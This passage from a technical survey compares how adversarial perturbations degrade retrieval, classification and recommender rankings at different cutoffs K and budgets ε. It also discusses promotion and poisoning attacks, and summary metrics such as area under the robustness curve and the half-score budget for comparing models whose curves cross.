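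The attack was also weaker when Wang and colleagues transferred noise trained on AlignedReID to three other pedestrian models. The absolute gap was largest at K = 1 on all three. For example, PCB's score fell from 88.6% to 31.7% at K = 1, a gap of 56.9 points, and from 97.3% to 53.2% at K = 10, a gap of 44.1 points.

They also limited how many pixels the attack could change, which is a different kind of budget:

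| Share of pixels changed | Absolute gap, K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 19.1 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Half | 52.5 | 42.0 | 35.7 |
| All | 90.4 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

When the attack uses a quarter of the pixels, the gap is more than twice as large at K = 1 as at K = 10. The gap is larger at K = 10 only when the attack is nearly complete, as was also the case when ε varied.

Image classifiers behave the same way if we treat their 1,000 possible labels as the gallery. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked the classifier Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, varying ε from 2 to 128 brightness steps. At ε = 2, a one-step attack halved top-1 accuracy and lowered top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Both then stayed roughly level, well above zero, until ε = 32. This is probably because the one-step attack searches crudely,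 since attacks with several steps did far more damage at small budgets.

They plotted this sweep as curves, but also printed scores for smaller samples. The strongest of their attacks pushes the image towards the label that the model considers least likely:

| ε (out of 255) | Clean top-1 | Clean top-5 | Attacked top-1 | Attacked top-5 | Absolute gap, top-1 | Absolute gap, top-5 | Relative gap, top-1 | Relative gap, top-5 |
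|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.5 | 92.2 | 20.6 | 44.1 | 54.9 | 48.1 | 73% | 52% |
| 4 | 80.4 | 90.2 | 9.8 | 24.5 | 70.6 | 65.7 | 88% | 73% |
| 8 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 78.4 | 91.1 | 100% | 93% |
| 16 | 79.4 | 96.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 99% | 99% |

The absolute gap is larger for top-1 at ε = 2 and 4 and larger for top-5 at ε = 8 and 16. The clean scores vary because each row comes from a different random sample of 102 images, where one image changes a score by about a point. The top-1 and top-5 gaps differ by only five to seven points at ε = 2 and 4, which could partly be chance, but the differences of 13 and 17 points at the two larger budgets are harder to explain by chance.

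Kurakin and colleagues then printed the altered images and photographed them with a phone, which blurred much of the fine noise. For the least-likely-label attack at ε = 16, top-1 accuracy was 71.1% on photographs of the clean images and 60.0% on photographs of the altered ones, an absolute gap of 11.1 points. Top-5 accuracy was 90.0% and 83.3%, so the gap was again smaller, at 6.7 points. Printing and photographing undid 72% of the successful attacks on top-1 and 85% of those on top-5, so an attack that had been nearly complete became partial. Kurakin and colleagues explain that a top-5 hit is easier to restore because the right label only has to return to the first five places, not to first place.

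## Do recommenders and text search behave the same way?

Ranking scores in recommenders and text search also fall further as the perturbation budget grows, and the top result is again the easiest to displace. But their budgets often limit something other than pixel changes, and in text even random changes can lower scores seriously. The effect of the cutoff also reverses when the attacker wants to push an item into the top K instead of out of it.

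### Noise on a recommender's embeddings

Many recommenders learn an embedding p_u for each user u and q_i for each item i from past purchases, plays or ratings. They score each item by s(u, i) = p_u · q_i, the user's predicted preference for it, and list the highest-scoring items. Their inputs are discrete events such as clicks, which can't be altered slightly the way pixels can. Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), introduced by He et al. (2018), therefore adds noise to the embeddings.

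APR builds on a standard training method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which compares an item i that the user chose with a random item j that the user did not. Its loss is

L(Θ) = −Σ ln σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j))

where Θ stands for all the embeddings and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when chosen items score well above the others. APR adds a second term, given by Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*:

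min over Θ of [ L(Θ) + α · max L(Θ + Δ) ], where the maximum is over all Δ with ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation searches for the noise Δ that does most to reverse the users' preferences. The outer minimisation adjusts the embeddings to keep the loss low with and without this noise, and α sets the weight of the noisy case.

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) explain in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* that this noise is used to find fragile models, in which a small shift in the learned values would ruin the rankings. Such a shift could happen when new users or products update the model. The noise does not represent an outside attacker, because anyone able to rewrite the embeddings could rewrite the recommendations directly. A loss at ε = 0.5 therefore doesn't show what a dishonest seller could achieve with a product photo.

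In the original experiments, adversarial noise with ε = 1 lowered nDCG@100 by 55%, while random noise of the same size lowered it by 10%. The attacker's advantage over random noise is much smaller here than for photographs, probably because the embeddings are short, with only 64 values each. If every embedding has its own budget, then by the √d rule adversarial noise should cause a shift about 8 times as large as random noise does, compared with 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour image. At ε = 0.5, adversarial noise lowered nDCG by 26.3% in an ordinary model but only 2.9% in one trained with APR.

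Those tests computed the noise in a single gradient step. Anelli and colleagues tried attacks with many steps, including PGD, on listening data from the music service Last.fm. They held out one track per user and checked where the model ranked it. With ε = 0.5, nDCG@10 changed as follows:

| Training | Clean | One step | 50 steps | Relative gap, one step | Relative gap, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
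| Ordinary | 0.203 | 0.122 | 0.005 | 40% | 97% |
| APR | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.111 | 11% | 54% |

APR trains on one-step noise and protects much better against it than against the stronger attack. After about 25 steps of that attack, the ordinary model did no better than random recommendations.

The comparison probably exaggerates the value of extra steps, because the two kinds of attack measure ε differently. The one-step noise has an ℓ2 length of exactly ε. The multi-step attacks let each embedding value change by at most ε and take steps of length ε/4. Anelli and colleagues found that 25 steps with ε ≈ 0.1 did as much damage as one step with ε = 0.5, and concluded that the multi-step attacks need only a fifth of the budget. But those 25 steps of 0.025 can add up to a length of 0.625, slightly more than the single step's 0.5. The different norms could explain most or all of the apparent reduction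 in budget.

The gap was also larger when the rating data were sparser. On subsets of a film-rating collection, PGD noise lowered nDCG by 43.8% when users had rated about 5% of the films, and by 28.9% when they had rated about 14%.

### Why this training can raise the clean score

In the Last.fm test, APR raised the clean nDCG@10 from 0.203 to 0.242, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers the clean score. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*. They proved that, in a simplified recommender with a single item, one round of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one round of ordinary training if ε stays below a limit. The limit is higher for users with longer embeddings.

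They therefore gave each user a separate ε, scaled to the length of that user's embedding. This raised the underlying model's average clean performance by 13.84% and cut attack success by 44.92% compared with the best earlier defence. The attackers in these tests added fake users to the training data, so their budget was the number of fake accounts, and the training ε did not limit the attack.

APR raises the clean score, but Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues found that it favoured popular items more strongly than ordinary training did and that its lists covered less of the catalogue. nDCG does not measure either effect.

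### Budgets counted in edits

For text, ε can be the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The smallest attack changes a whole character, so text has no equivalent of the barely measurable pixel changes that can push relevant results out of first place in image search.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of one and two edits to a caption on CLIP, which had to find the photographs matching 1,000 COCO captions. The attack moved each caption's embedding towards that of an unrelated sentence. It could not create new English words, since turning "cat" into "car" would change what the user is asking for. The table compares an ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 with a version whose image and text encoders were both adversarially trained.

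| Model | Edits | R@1 | R@5 | Absolute gap, K = 1 | Absolute gap, K = 5 | Relative gap, K = 1 | Relative gap, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 49.1 | 73.8 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 1 | 37.3 | 62.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 24% | 15% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 30.7 | 52.8 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 38% | 29% |
| Robust | 0 | 48.7 | 73.7 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Robust | 1 | 45.1 | 69.4 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 7% | 6% |
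| Robust | 2 | 40.2 | 65.1 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 17% | 12% |

The ordinary model lost almost a quarter of its R@1 after a single typo. Its absolute gap was slightly larger at K = 1 after one edit and larger at K = 5 after two, the same reversal as in the image attacks. In two larger CLIP models, the absolute gap was still larger at K = 1 after two edits. The relative gap was larger at K = 1 for every model and budget.

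The worst-case scores under attack may be lower than these. The attack steers each query towards a chosen sentence instead of looking for the worst possible ranking, and the figures are averages over three such sentences. Practical attacks also test only some of the possible edits, because with an alphabet of 100 characters, a 50-character caption has roughly 10,000 one-edit versions and tens of millions of two-edit versions.

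Adversarial training lowered clean R@1 by only 0.4 points for ViT-L/14, but by 4.7 points for the larger ViT-g/14. Part of the benefit came from training on any typos at all. In a separate test on classifying news stories, training on random edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, and training on edits chosen to be harmful raised it by 18.7. By contrast, training on random noise hardly helped in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits.

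### Changes that nobody chose for their harm

Random pixel noise mostly cancels out, but a typo in a six-word query does not. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues misspelled one random keyword per query and measured nDCG@10 on the web-search dataset MS MARCO. Contriever, an older embedding model, lost about 42% of its score. Three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models lost 6% to 12%, but two that specialise in queries requiring reasoning lost about 27%.

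Replacing one word with a synonym lowered the score by 22% to 27% for all eight retrievers, even those that handled typos well. Query length probably matters too. Paraphrasing lowered scores by 13% to 20% on MS MARCO, where queries average six words, but by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where they average nearly 18. One edit changes a larger share of a short query, so attacks with the same number of edits can differ in severity.

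Changes that aren't designed to lower the score can even raise it. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) altered the queries of BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,398 questions that require reasoning to match to the right documents. They replaced one to three words with synonyms, or inserted one or two unrelated words or word fragments. The scores are nDCG@10 in per cent.

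| Retriever | Clean | Synonyms | Inserted tokens | Share kept, synonyms | Share kept, insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Qwen2 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 24.3 | 105% | 104% |
| ReasonIR | 24.1 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 78% | 82% |

The gap for GTE-Qwen2 is negative, at −1.2 points for synonyms and −1.0 for insertions. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some changes happened to add useful search terms, though differences this small could also be partly due to chance. They call the insertions "adversarial" but did not search for the most harmful tokens.

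A worst-case attack cannot produce a negative gap. Suppose random synonyms break 50 of 1,000 queries and repair 80 that had failed, so the measured R@10 rises by three points. An attacker with the same budget could break the same 50 queries and leave the other 80 unrepaired, so the worst-case gap is at least five points. A model that keeps 105% of its clean score under random edits may still be easy to attack.

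ReasonIR had a slightly higher clean score than GTE-Qwen2, but both kinds of change lowered its score by about a fifth. These losses show that ReasonIR can fail without an attacker, for example when a user words a question differently, but they do not measure its worst case either.

### When the attacker wants an item in

For promotion, the relevant radius is the smallest change that brings the attacker's item into the top K for query q. Call it ρ_K(q). Unlike r_K, it can only shrink or stay the same as K grows. The success rate of the best possible attack,

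P_K(ε) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q 1[ρ_K(q) ≤ ε]

therefore rises with both ε and K. Under demotion, K = 1 gives the lowest attacked score. Under promotion, K = 1 gives the lowest success rate, and a larger K is the more severe test. If a second model re-sorts the top hundred results, or a language model reads them all, an item in place 80 may already have achieved what the attacker wanted.

Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, tested two systems, DSE and ColPali, that search pictures of web pages instead of their text. They took 100 screenshots that had ranked near the very bottom of about 1.2 million for the test queries. They altered each one to match a large set of training queries and put it back in the collection alone. They then counted how often it appeared in the top K for 3,610 queries that the attack had not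 used:

| System | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 11.8% | 32.4% | 41.9% | 70.0% |
| ColPali | 10.3% | 20.5% | 26.4% | 52.0% |

At K = 1 the two systems look about equally vulnerable, but at K = 10 the altered page appears in the results for 41.86% of queries with DSE and 26.4% with ColPali. The screenshots ranked near the bottom before the attack, so almost all of this success came from the attack.

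These results have no ε in the usual sense, because the attack could give any pixel any valid colour, and the altered pages were visibly damaged. Zhuang and colleagues also varied the share of pixels that the attack could change at each step. For groups of ten related queries known in advance, 0.5% to 1% per step was enough to put the page in the top five every time. With no such limit, the page took first place for every query in all 3,000 trials. Promoting an item for thousands of unknown queries is much harder than for a few known ones, so a success rate means little without the number and type of target queries.

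Attackers can also add more items. Li and colleagues, who had full access to the retriever, inserted 10 or 50 texts of 50 tokens each into collections of millions of documents. They counted an attack as successful if any of these texts reached the top 20.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, 10 texts | Natural Questions, 50 texts | HotpotQA, 10 texts | HotpotQA, 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
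| BGE-M3 | 6.3% | 21.2% | 22.7% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 4.5% | 14.8% | 15.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The number of texts acts as the budget here, and attack success rises with it for every retriever except GTE, which scored zero for reasons the researchers could not explain. Texts computed on one retriever worked on another less than 1% of the time for every pair of models.

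### Promotion in recommenders that use product photos

Some shopping platforms use product photos to recommend new items that nobody has bought yet, which gives sellers a reason to alter the photos. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, tested such alterations on three recommenders. For each user, they added one new item to about a thousand promising candidates and checked whether it reached the top five. An ordinary new item reached the top five for an average of 35 out of about 34,000 users. After an attack that changed its photo by up to 32 brightness steps, it did so for more than 20,000.

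That attack used every user's embedding, which only an insider would have, so Liu and Larson treat it as an upper bound. A much simpler attack pasted a picture of a bestselling pair of jeans into the product photo. On one recommender, this put the new item in the top five for 582 users. This attack changes what the photo shows, so ε does not apply to it.

Liu and Larson also tested AMR, a version of APR for recommenders that use images, and found that it did not remove the threat. AMR adds its training noise to the features that a network extracts from a photo, not to the photo itself. A more recent defence, *Band Together* (2026), uses adversarial training specifically against promotion attacks.

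A promoted item may have been in some users' top K before the attack, so the success rate at a large K can be high even if the attack achieved little. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, report exposure, the share of users who see the item in their top K, with and without an attack. Two of their recommenders gave these results for unpopular beauty products:

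| Recommender | K | Exposure before | Exposure after | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 5 | 0.95% | 1.49% | 0.54 | 57% |
| VBPR | 10 | 2.70% | 2.73% | 0.03 | 1% |
| VBPR | 20 | 6.70% | 6.74% | 0.04 | 1% |
| DVBPR | 5 | 1.53% | 1.71% | 0.18 | 12% |
| DVBPR | 10 | 3.13% | 3.36% | 0.23 | 7% |
| DVBPR | 20 | 6.39% | 6.67% | 0.28 | 4% |

The gain from the attack does not always rise with K, although exposure after the attack does. On VBPR, the attack mostly moved items from places 6 to 10 into the top five, so the gain almost disappears at K = 10. On DVBPR, the gain in points grows with K. Across all six combinations of recommender and dataset, the relative gain was smaller at K = 20 than at K = 5.

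The effects are far smaller than those of Liu and Larson's insider attack. Chen and colleagues also ran an earlier Liu and Larson attack, which imitates a popular item's photo and does not use the users' embeddings. With a budget of 32 brightness steps, it changed exposure by between −11% and +1%. The attacker's knowledge of the users may therefore matter more than ε, although the two papers also used different datasets and candidate lists.

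### Why nDCG can miss a promoted item

Chen and colleagues found that their attack barely changed the recommenders' overall accuracy. Promoting one item moves each other item on a user's list down by at most one place, and nDCG changes only if the item that the test counts as correct moves.

Suppose a recommender places the correct item in the top ten for 10% of users, with 1% of all users at each place. The average nDCG@10 is then 0.0454. An attacker then moves an item from outside everyone's top ten to first place for a representative 5% of users. On those lists, correct items in places 1 to 9 move down one place, and those in place 10 drop out of the top ten. The average nDCG@10 falls to 0.0449, a loss of about 1%. On a platform with 100,000 users, the promoted item now appears in 5,000 top-ten lists, up from none.

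If the promoted item took first place for every user, nDCG@10 would fall by 22%. So an attacker who promotes one product to a small share of customers can gain thousands of views while average accuracy stays almost the same.

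## How can two models be compared when their curves cross?

Two retrieval models usually differ in their clean scores and in how fast those scores fall as the perturbation budget grows. If the model with the higher clean score declines faster, the robustness curves can cross, and the better choice then depends on the budget.

### Any ranking can reverse

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* illustrates the problem using two boundaries that both separate the same two classes of points without error. The smooth boundary passes within ε of half the points and stays more than 2ε from the rest. The squiggly one passes every point at a distance between ε and 2ε. With a budget of ε, an attacker can cause half the points to be misclassified under the smooth boundary and none under the squiggly one. With a budget of 2ε, the attacker can still cause only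 half to be misclassified under the smooth boundary, but all of them under the squiggly one. Reporting a single budget can therefore make either model look far better, depending on the budget chosen.

The paper also proves that the order can reverse any number of times. For any two finite sets of budgets with no value in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers, both perfect on clean inputs, such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

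The proof puts all the inputs on a line. To make model A win at budgets 1 and 3 and model B win at 2 and 4, we put A's boundary at −4 and B's at +4. We place four inputs of one class to the left of −4, at distances of 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 from A's boundary, and three inputs of the other class to the right of +4, at distances of 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 from B's boundary. Both models classify all seven correctly. Each input is more than 8 away from the farther boundary, so at these budgets an attacker can break only the left-hand inputs for A and only the right-hand inputs for B.

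| Budget | Still correct, model A | Still correct, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

More inputs would add more crossings. The same construction works for R@1 if the gallery consists of two items on a line, because the nearest item changes halfway between them. The paper's main text states the result for any two disjoint sets of budgets, but the proof covers only finite sets. The broader claim is false, since A cannot lead at every rational budget while B leads at every irrational one. The error makes little practical difference because nobody tests infinitely many budgets.

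The theorem does not establish how often real curves cross, but they cross several times in the paper's measurements of small CIFAR-10 networks from 2020 or earlier. Of four networks with different defences, the one with ordinary adversarial training was the most accurate at 1/255, with 62%, but it was third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, with 8%. A network trained to minimise a provable bound on its error ranked third at 1/255 and first at the two larger budgets.

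Changing the norm can also create or remove a crossing. Even for linear classifiers, a new norm rescales the ε axis by a factor that differs from model to model, so two curves can cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

### Two defences for place recognition

Kira and colleagues found that the curves crossed at very small budgets in place recognition. They tested SuperVLAD and BoQ on the street-view benchmarks Pitts30k and MSLS, and on SPED and Nordland, which involve strong changes of season and lighting. Their white-box attacks used ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The original models failed on almost every query at 1/255 and scored zero at the larger budgets.

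The researchers then fine-tuned each model in two ways, using attacks of up to 4/255. Plain adversarial training teaches the model to keep an attacked photograph closer to a correct image than to the nearest wrong ones. The model can rearrange its embeddings in any way that achieves this, even if the ranking of clean photographs gets worse. Anchored fine-tuning limits these changes with the anchor, a loss term that keeps attacked embeddings close to the original model's clean ones. It also uses a different ranking loss, but in a separate comparison the choice of loss made almost no difference.

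The table gives R@1 in per cent, averaged over the four benchmarks. The results for each kind of training come from the model version that resisted attack best in validation.

| Model | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Absolute gap, 2/255 | Absolute gap, 4/255 | Relative gap, 2/255 | Relative gap, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | Original | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 100% | 100% |
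| SuperVLAD | Plain adversarial | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 | 15.3 | 29.7 | 25% | 48% |
| SuperVLAD | Anchored | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 49.1 | 36% | 68% |
| BoQ | Original | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 100% | 100% |
| BoQ | Plain adversarial | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 | 16.2 | 31.8 | 26% | 50% |
| BoQ | Anchored | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 | 24.5 | 48.3 | 33% | 65% |

Anchored fine-tuning starts about ten points higher than plain adversarial training, is close to it at 2/255, and trails it by six to nine points at 4/255. For both models on all four benchmarks, anchored fine-tuning was ahead at 0 and 1/255, the curves crossed near 2/255, and plain adversarial training was ahead at 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, twice the training budget, the anchored models kept between 0.0% and 6.4%, depending on the benchmark, and the plain ones kept between 0.4% and 31.0%. Several checks on SuperVLAD found no sign of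 gradient masking.

The averages at 2/255 hide differences between benchmarks. The anchored version was significantly better on MSLS for both models and on Nordland for BoQ. Plain adversarial training was significantly better on Nordland for SuperVLAD. In the other four cases, the difference could be due to chance.

### Setting a limit on the clean loss

The balance between clean and attacked scores also shifts during training, so each method produces a whole series of models. Kira and colleagues chose among them with a rule that they had fixed before the experiments. A version may lose at most five points of clean R@1 on the validation set, and among those that qualify, the most robust one wins:

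choose the version e with the highest S_e, subject to C₀ − C_e ≤ 5

Here C₀ is the original model's clean R@1, C_e is version e's clean R@1, and S_e is the average of version e's R@1 at 2/255 and 4/255.

Under this rule, anchored fine-tuning reached a robust score S of 47.3 on SuperVLAD and 55.3 on BoQ. Plain adversarial training had no version within the limit. After three passes through the training schedule, it had already lost 9.5 clean points on SuperVLAD and 6.9 on BoQ, so its entry is the original model, with a robust score of zero.

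The result changes if the limit on lost clean score is loose enough. With a limit of ten points, plain adversarial training reached 21.7 on SuperVLAD and 28.7 on BoQ, still far behind anchored fine-tuning. It overtook anchored fine-tuning only when its clean score had dropped by 14.3 points on SuperVLAD and 13.0 on BoQ, and it peaked at 56.1 and 58.3, respectively. The rule does not prove that one method is better, but it makes explicit how much clean score is given up for robustness, and a reader who would accept a different drop can see which method to prefer.

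Outside the validation cities, Copenhagen and San Francisco, the anchored SuperVLAD stayed within the five-point limit only on Pitts30k, where it lost 1.6 clean points. It lost 9.4 on MSLS, 17.0 on Nordland and 21.1 on SPED. Some of that loss came from fine-tuning itself, since a copy of SuperVLAD fine-tuned without attacks lost 2.8 points on MSLS and 6.5 on Nordland. Anyone who adopts a five-point limit should check it on pictures from the place where the system will run.

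### Why the smaller gap can belong to the worse model

At 2/255, the anchored BoQ has a larger gap than the plain one, both in points (24.5 against 16.2) and as a share of the clean score (33% against 26%). Yet it scores higher on clean photographs (74.3% against 63.4%) and under attack (49.8% against 47.2%). Choosing the model with the smaller gap, by either measure, would mean choosing the one that scores lower in both conditions.

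The difference between two gaps is the clean lead minus the attacked lead. With a for the anchored model and p for the plain one,

Gᵃ(ε) − Gᵖ(ε) = [Aᵃ(0) − Aᵖ(0)] − [Aᵃ(ε) − Aᵖ(ε)] = 10.9 − 2.6 = 8.3 points

A model that leads in both conditions still has the larger absolute gap if its lead shrinks under attack. It also has the larger relative gap if its lead shrinks as a percentage of the other model's score. Here the anchored model scores 17% higher than the plain one without an attack, but only 6% higher under attack. The gaps are approximate because only a sample of the queries were attacked, but both models were tested on the same queries in each condition.

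Image search with CLIP provides an even clearer case. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports mAP on two collections of landmark photographs, from Oxford and Paris, with 70 queries each. One robust encoder learned without labels to keep the embeddings of attacked images close to the original model's embeddings of the clean ones, which is where Kira and colleagues took their anchor from. Another learned to match attacked images to their ImageNet labels. These are the results at 4/255 for encoders with the same convolutional design:

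| Encoder | Oxford, clean | Oxford, attacked | Absolute gap | Paris, clean | Paris, attacked | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 44.7 | 0.9 | 43.8 | 74.6 | 2.4 | 72.2 |
| Robust, without labels | 42.2 | 33.4 | 8.8 | 64.1 | 58.6 | 5.5 |
| Robust, with labels | 34.1 | 32.1 | 2.0 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 1.4 |

The encoder trained without labels has a clean mAP within 2.5 points of ordinary CLIP's on Oxford and within 10.5 points on Paris. Under attack it keeps most of that score, while ordinary CLIP loses nearly all of its score. The encoder trained with labels has by far the smallest gaps, but it scores lower than the other robust encoder in all four columns of scores. The same happened when a vision transformer replaced the convolutional network. The attack pushed each query's embedding as far as possible from its original position without using the gallery, so an attack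 on the ranking itself might lower the scores further.

Choosing between the two robust encoders involves no trade-off, because one is better at both measured budgets. A comparison should start by checking for this. If one model's curve lies above the other's at zero and at every budget a realistic attacker might have, the size of the gap between clean and attacked scores doesn't affect the choice.

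### What a single number hides

When curves cross, the usual single-number summaries can give conflicting results, as they do for the two fine-tuned versions of SuperVLAD. The averages and threshold budgets below are rough because they come from straight lines drawn between the mean scores at 0, 2 and 4/255.

| Summary | Plain adversarial | Anchored | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| R@1 at 2/255 | 46.4% | 46.1% | About equal |
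| R@1 at 4/255 | 32.0% | 22.8% | Plain |
| Average R@1 from 0 to 2/255 | 54.1% | 59.0% | Anchored |
| Average R@1 from 0 to 4/255 | 46.6% | 46.7% | About equal |
| Budget at which R@1 halves | Just over 4/255 | 2.9/255 | Plain |
| Budget at which R@1 reaches 50% | 1.5/255 | 1.7/255 | Anchored |

The simplest summary is the attacked score at one standard budget, A_K(ε*). Leaderboards use it because it needs only one attack per query and lets readers compare results from different papers. It also works when engineers know the attacker's budget. But it doesn't show how a model scores at other budgets, and developers can train towards it. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* found that curves for two sets of small greyscale images changed slope close to the budget used in training. This could mean that training had moved the boundaries only just beyond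 the tested budget.

A standard budget also has to suit the data. In a sample of German traffic signs, the paper found two images of different classes whose pixel values differed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of half that difference, about 9/255, can turn both into the same image, so no classifier can get both right. For handwritten digits, the smallest such difference between classes was 0.88. A budget of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for digits, but no classifier could classify all the traffic signs correctly under it.

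#### Area under the curve

Averaging the attacked score over an interval of budgets uses more of the curve:

area score = (1/E) ∫₀ᴱ A_K(ε) dε

where E is the largest budget considered. Since a query counts towards A_K(ε) until ε reaches its critical radius, this is the same as

(1/|Q|) Σ_q min(r_K(q), E) / E

The area score is thus the average critical radius divided by E, counting any radius above E as E. A query with a critical radius of E/2 scores 0.5, and one with a radius of E or more scores 1.

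Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this kind of area for comparing attacks whose success curves cross. They ask evaluators to state the interval, which is just as important when comparing models. The anchored SuperVLAD is ahead by about five points when the interval is 0 to 2/255, but the two versions are level when it is 0 to 4/255. Extending it to 8/255 would put plain adversarial training ahead, because it leads at both 4/255 and 8/255. The area also weights all budgets in the interval equally, although an attacker who can use 4/255 has no reason to stop at 1/255.

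The number of measured budgets also affects the area under the curve. The original SuperVLAD averages 21% when straight lines join its scores at only 0, 2 and 4/255. Adding its score of zero at 1/255 halves that average to 10.5%. Wu and colleagues let evaluators either join the points or fit a smooth polynomial through them. The polynomial is risky because it can rise between two points, while a true robustness curve never rises.

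#### Adversarial hypervolume

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, argue that a summary should also reflect how confidently a classifier is right. For each input, let F(z) be the lowest margin that an attacker can reach with a change of size z. The margin is the probability the model gives to the correct label minus the highest probability it gives to any other, or zero if the model is wrong. Averaged over the test inputs, the adversarial hypervolume is

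AH = (1/E) ∫₀ᴱ F(z) dz

This would equal the area score if every positive F(z) counted as 1. Guo and colleagues compute it from ten evenly spaced budgets, and doubling the number of budgets roughly halves the error.

Hypervolume can distinguish models that score about the same at a single budget. For example, two weak defences may both score near zero at the standard budget even though one scores higher at smaller ones. Guo and colleagues used hypervolume to compare simple filters such as JPEG compression. Their baseline is unclear, though, because the paper reports hypervolumes of 0.001 and 0.213 in different tables for what appears to be the same undefended network.

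Differences in confidence can also give the less accurate model the higher hypervolume. With ℓ∞ budgets up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one network had a clean accuracy of 92.4% and an attacked accuracy of 72.4%, while another had 86.7% and 60.3%. The second network had a hypervolume of 0.51, against 0.43 for the first. Guo and colleagues attribute such cases to lower confidence in the more accurate model. But a developer can make a classifier more or less confident by rescaling its outputs. This would change its hypervolume without changing its answers at any budget, so its robustness curve would stay the same.

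In retrieval, the natural substitute for confidence is the correct item's lead over the nearest wrong item. Leads are hard to compare across models because doubling the length of every embedding doubles every lead without changing the rankings.

#### The budget that halves the score

The half-score budget is the smallest one that removes half the clean score:

ε½ = min { ε : A_K(ε) ≤ A_K(0)/2 }

Two models whose curves cross can be compared by the budget at which an attack breaks half of the queries each model gets right when clean. This budget is the median critical radius of those queries. It measures the size of the change an attacker must make, requires no standard ε, and is not distorted by a few queries with very large radii. An evaluator can find it with a few attack runs by repeatedly narrowing the interval that contains it.

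The half-score budget is relative to the clean score, so it can favour a weak model, just as the relative gap can. A model that finds the right place for only 10% of clean photographs could have a large half-score budget if those few queries were hard to break. Measuring the budget at which R@1 falls to a fixed level, such as 50%, avoids this problem but gives zero to any model that starts below that level. On both SuperVLAD and BoQ, the half-score budget favours plain adversarial training, while the budget at 50% R@1 favours anchored fine-tuning.

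In 2019, Dong and colleagues reported the median size of the smallest successful change over all test images, which is close to the 50% level. Two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, PGD-AT and TRADES, had medians of 0.030 and 0.037 under an iterative gradient attack. At a budget of 8/255, their accuracies were 48.3% and 56.8%. TRADES did better on both measures, but PGD-AT was more accurate on clean images (87.3% against 84.9%) and at a budget of 0.15. The curves therefore cross at least twice, and the median and the score at 8/255 don't show either crossing.

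### Weighing clean queries against attacked ones

A single number is easier to defend if it reflects how the system will be used. Suppose a share s of queries come under attack at budget ε and the rest are clean. The expected score is

(1 − s) A_K(0) + s A_K(ε) = A_K(0) − s G_K(ε)

In this formula, the gap is the loss per attacked query, and it is meaningful only alongside the clean score it is subtracted from.

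For attacks at 4/255 on SuperVLAD, the original model has the highest mean score if attackers alter fewer than about 35% of the queries. The anchored version scores highest between 35% and 53%, and plain adversarial training scores highest above that. At 2/255, the anchored version overtakes the original at about 21%. This threshold depends heavily on how much the defence lowers the clean score. On Pitts30k, anchoring lowers the clean score by only 1.6 points, and the threshold at 2/255 is 2% of the queries. On Nordland, it lowers the clean score by 17 points, and the threshold is 41%.

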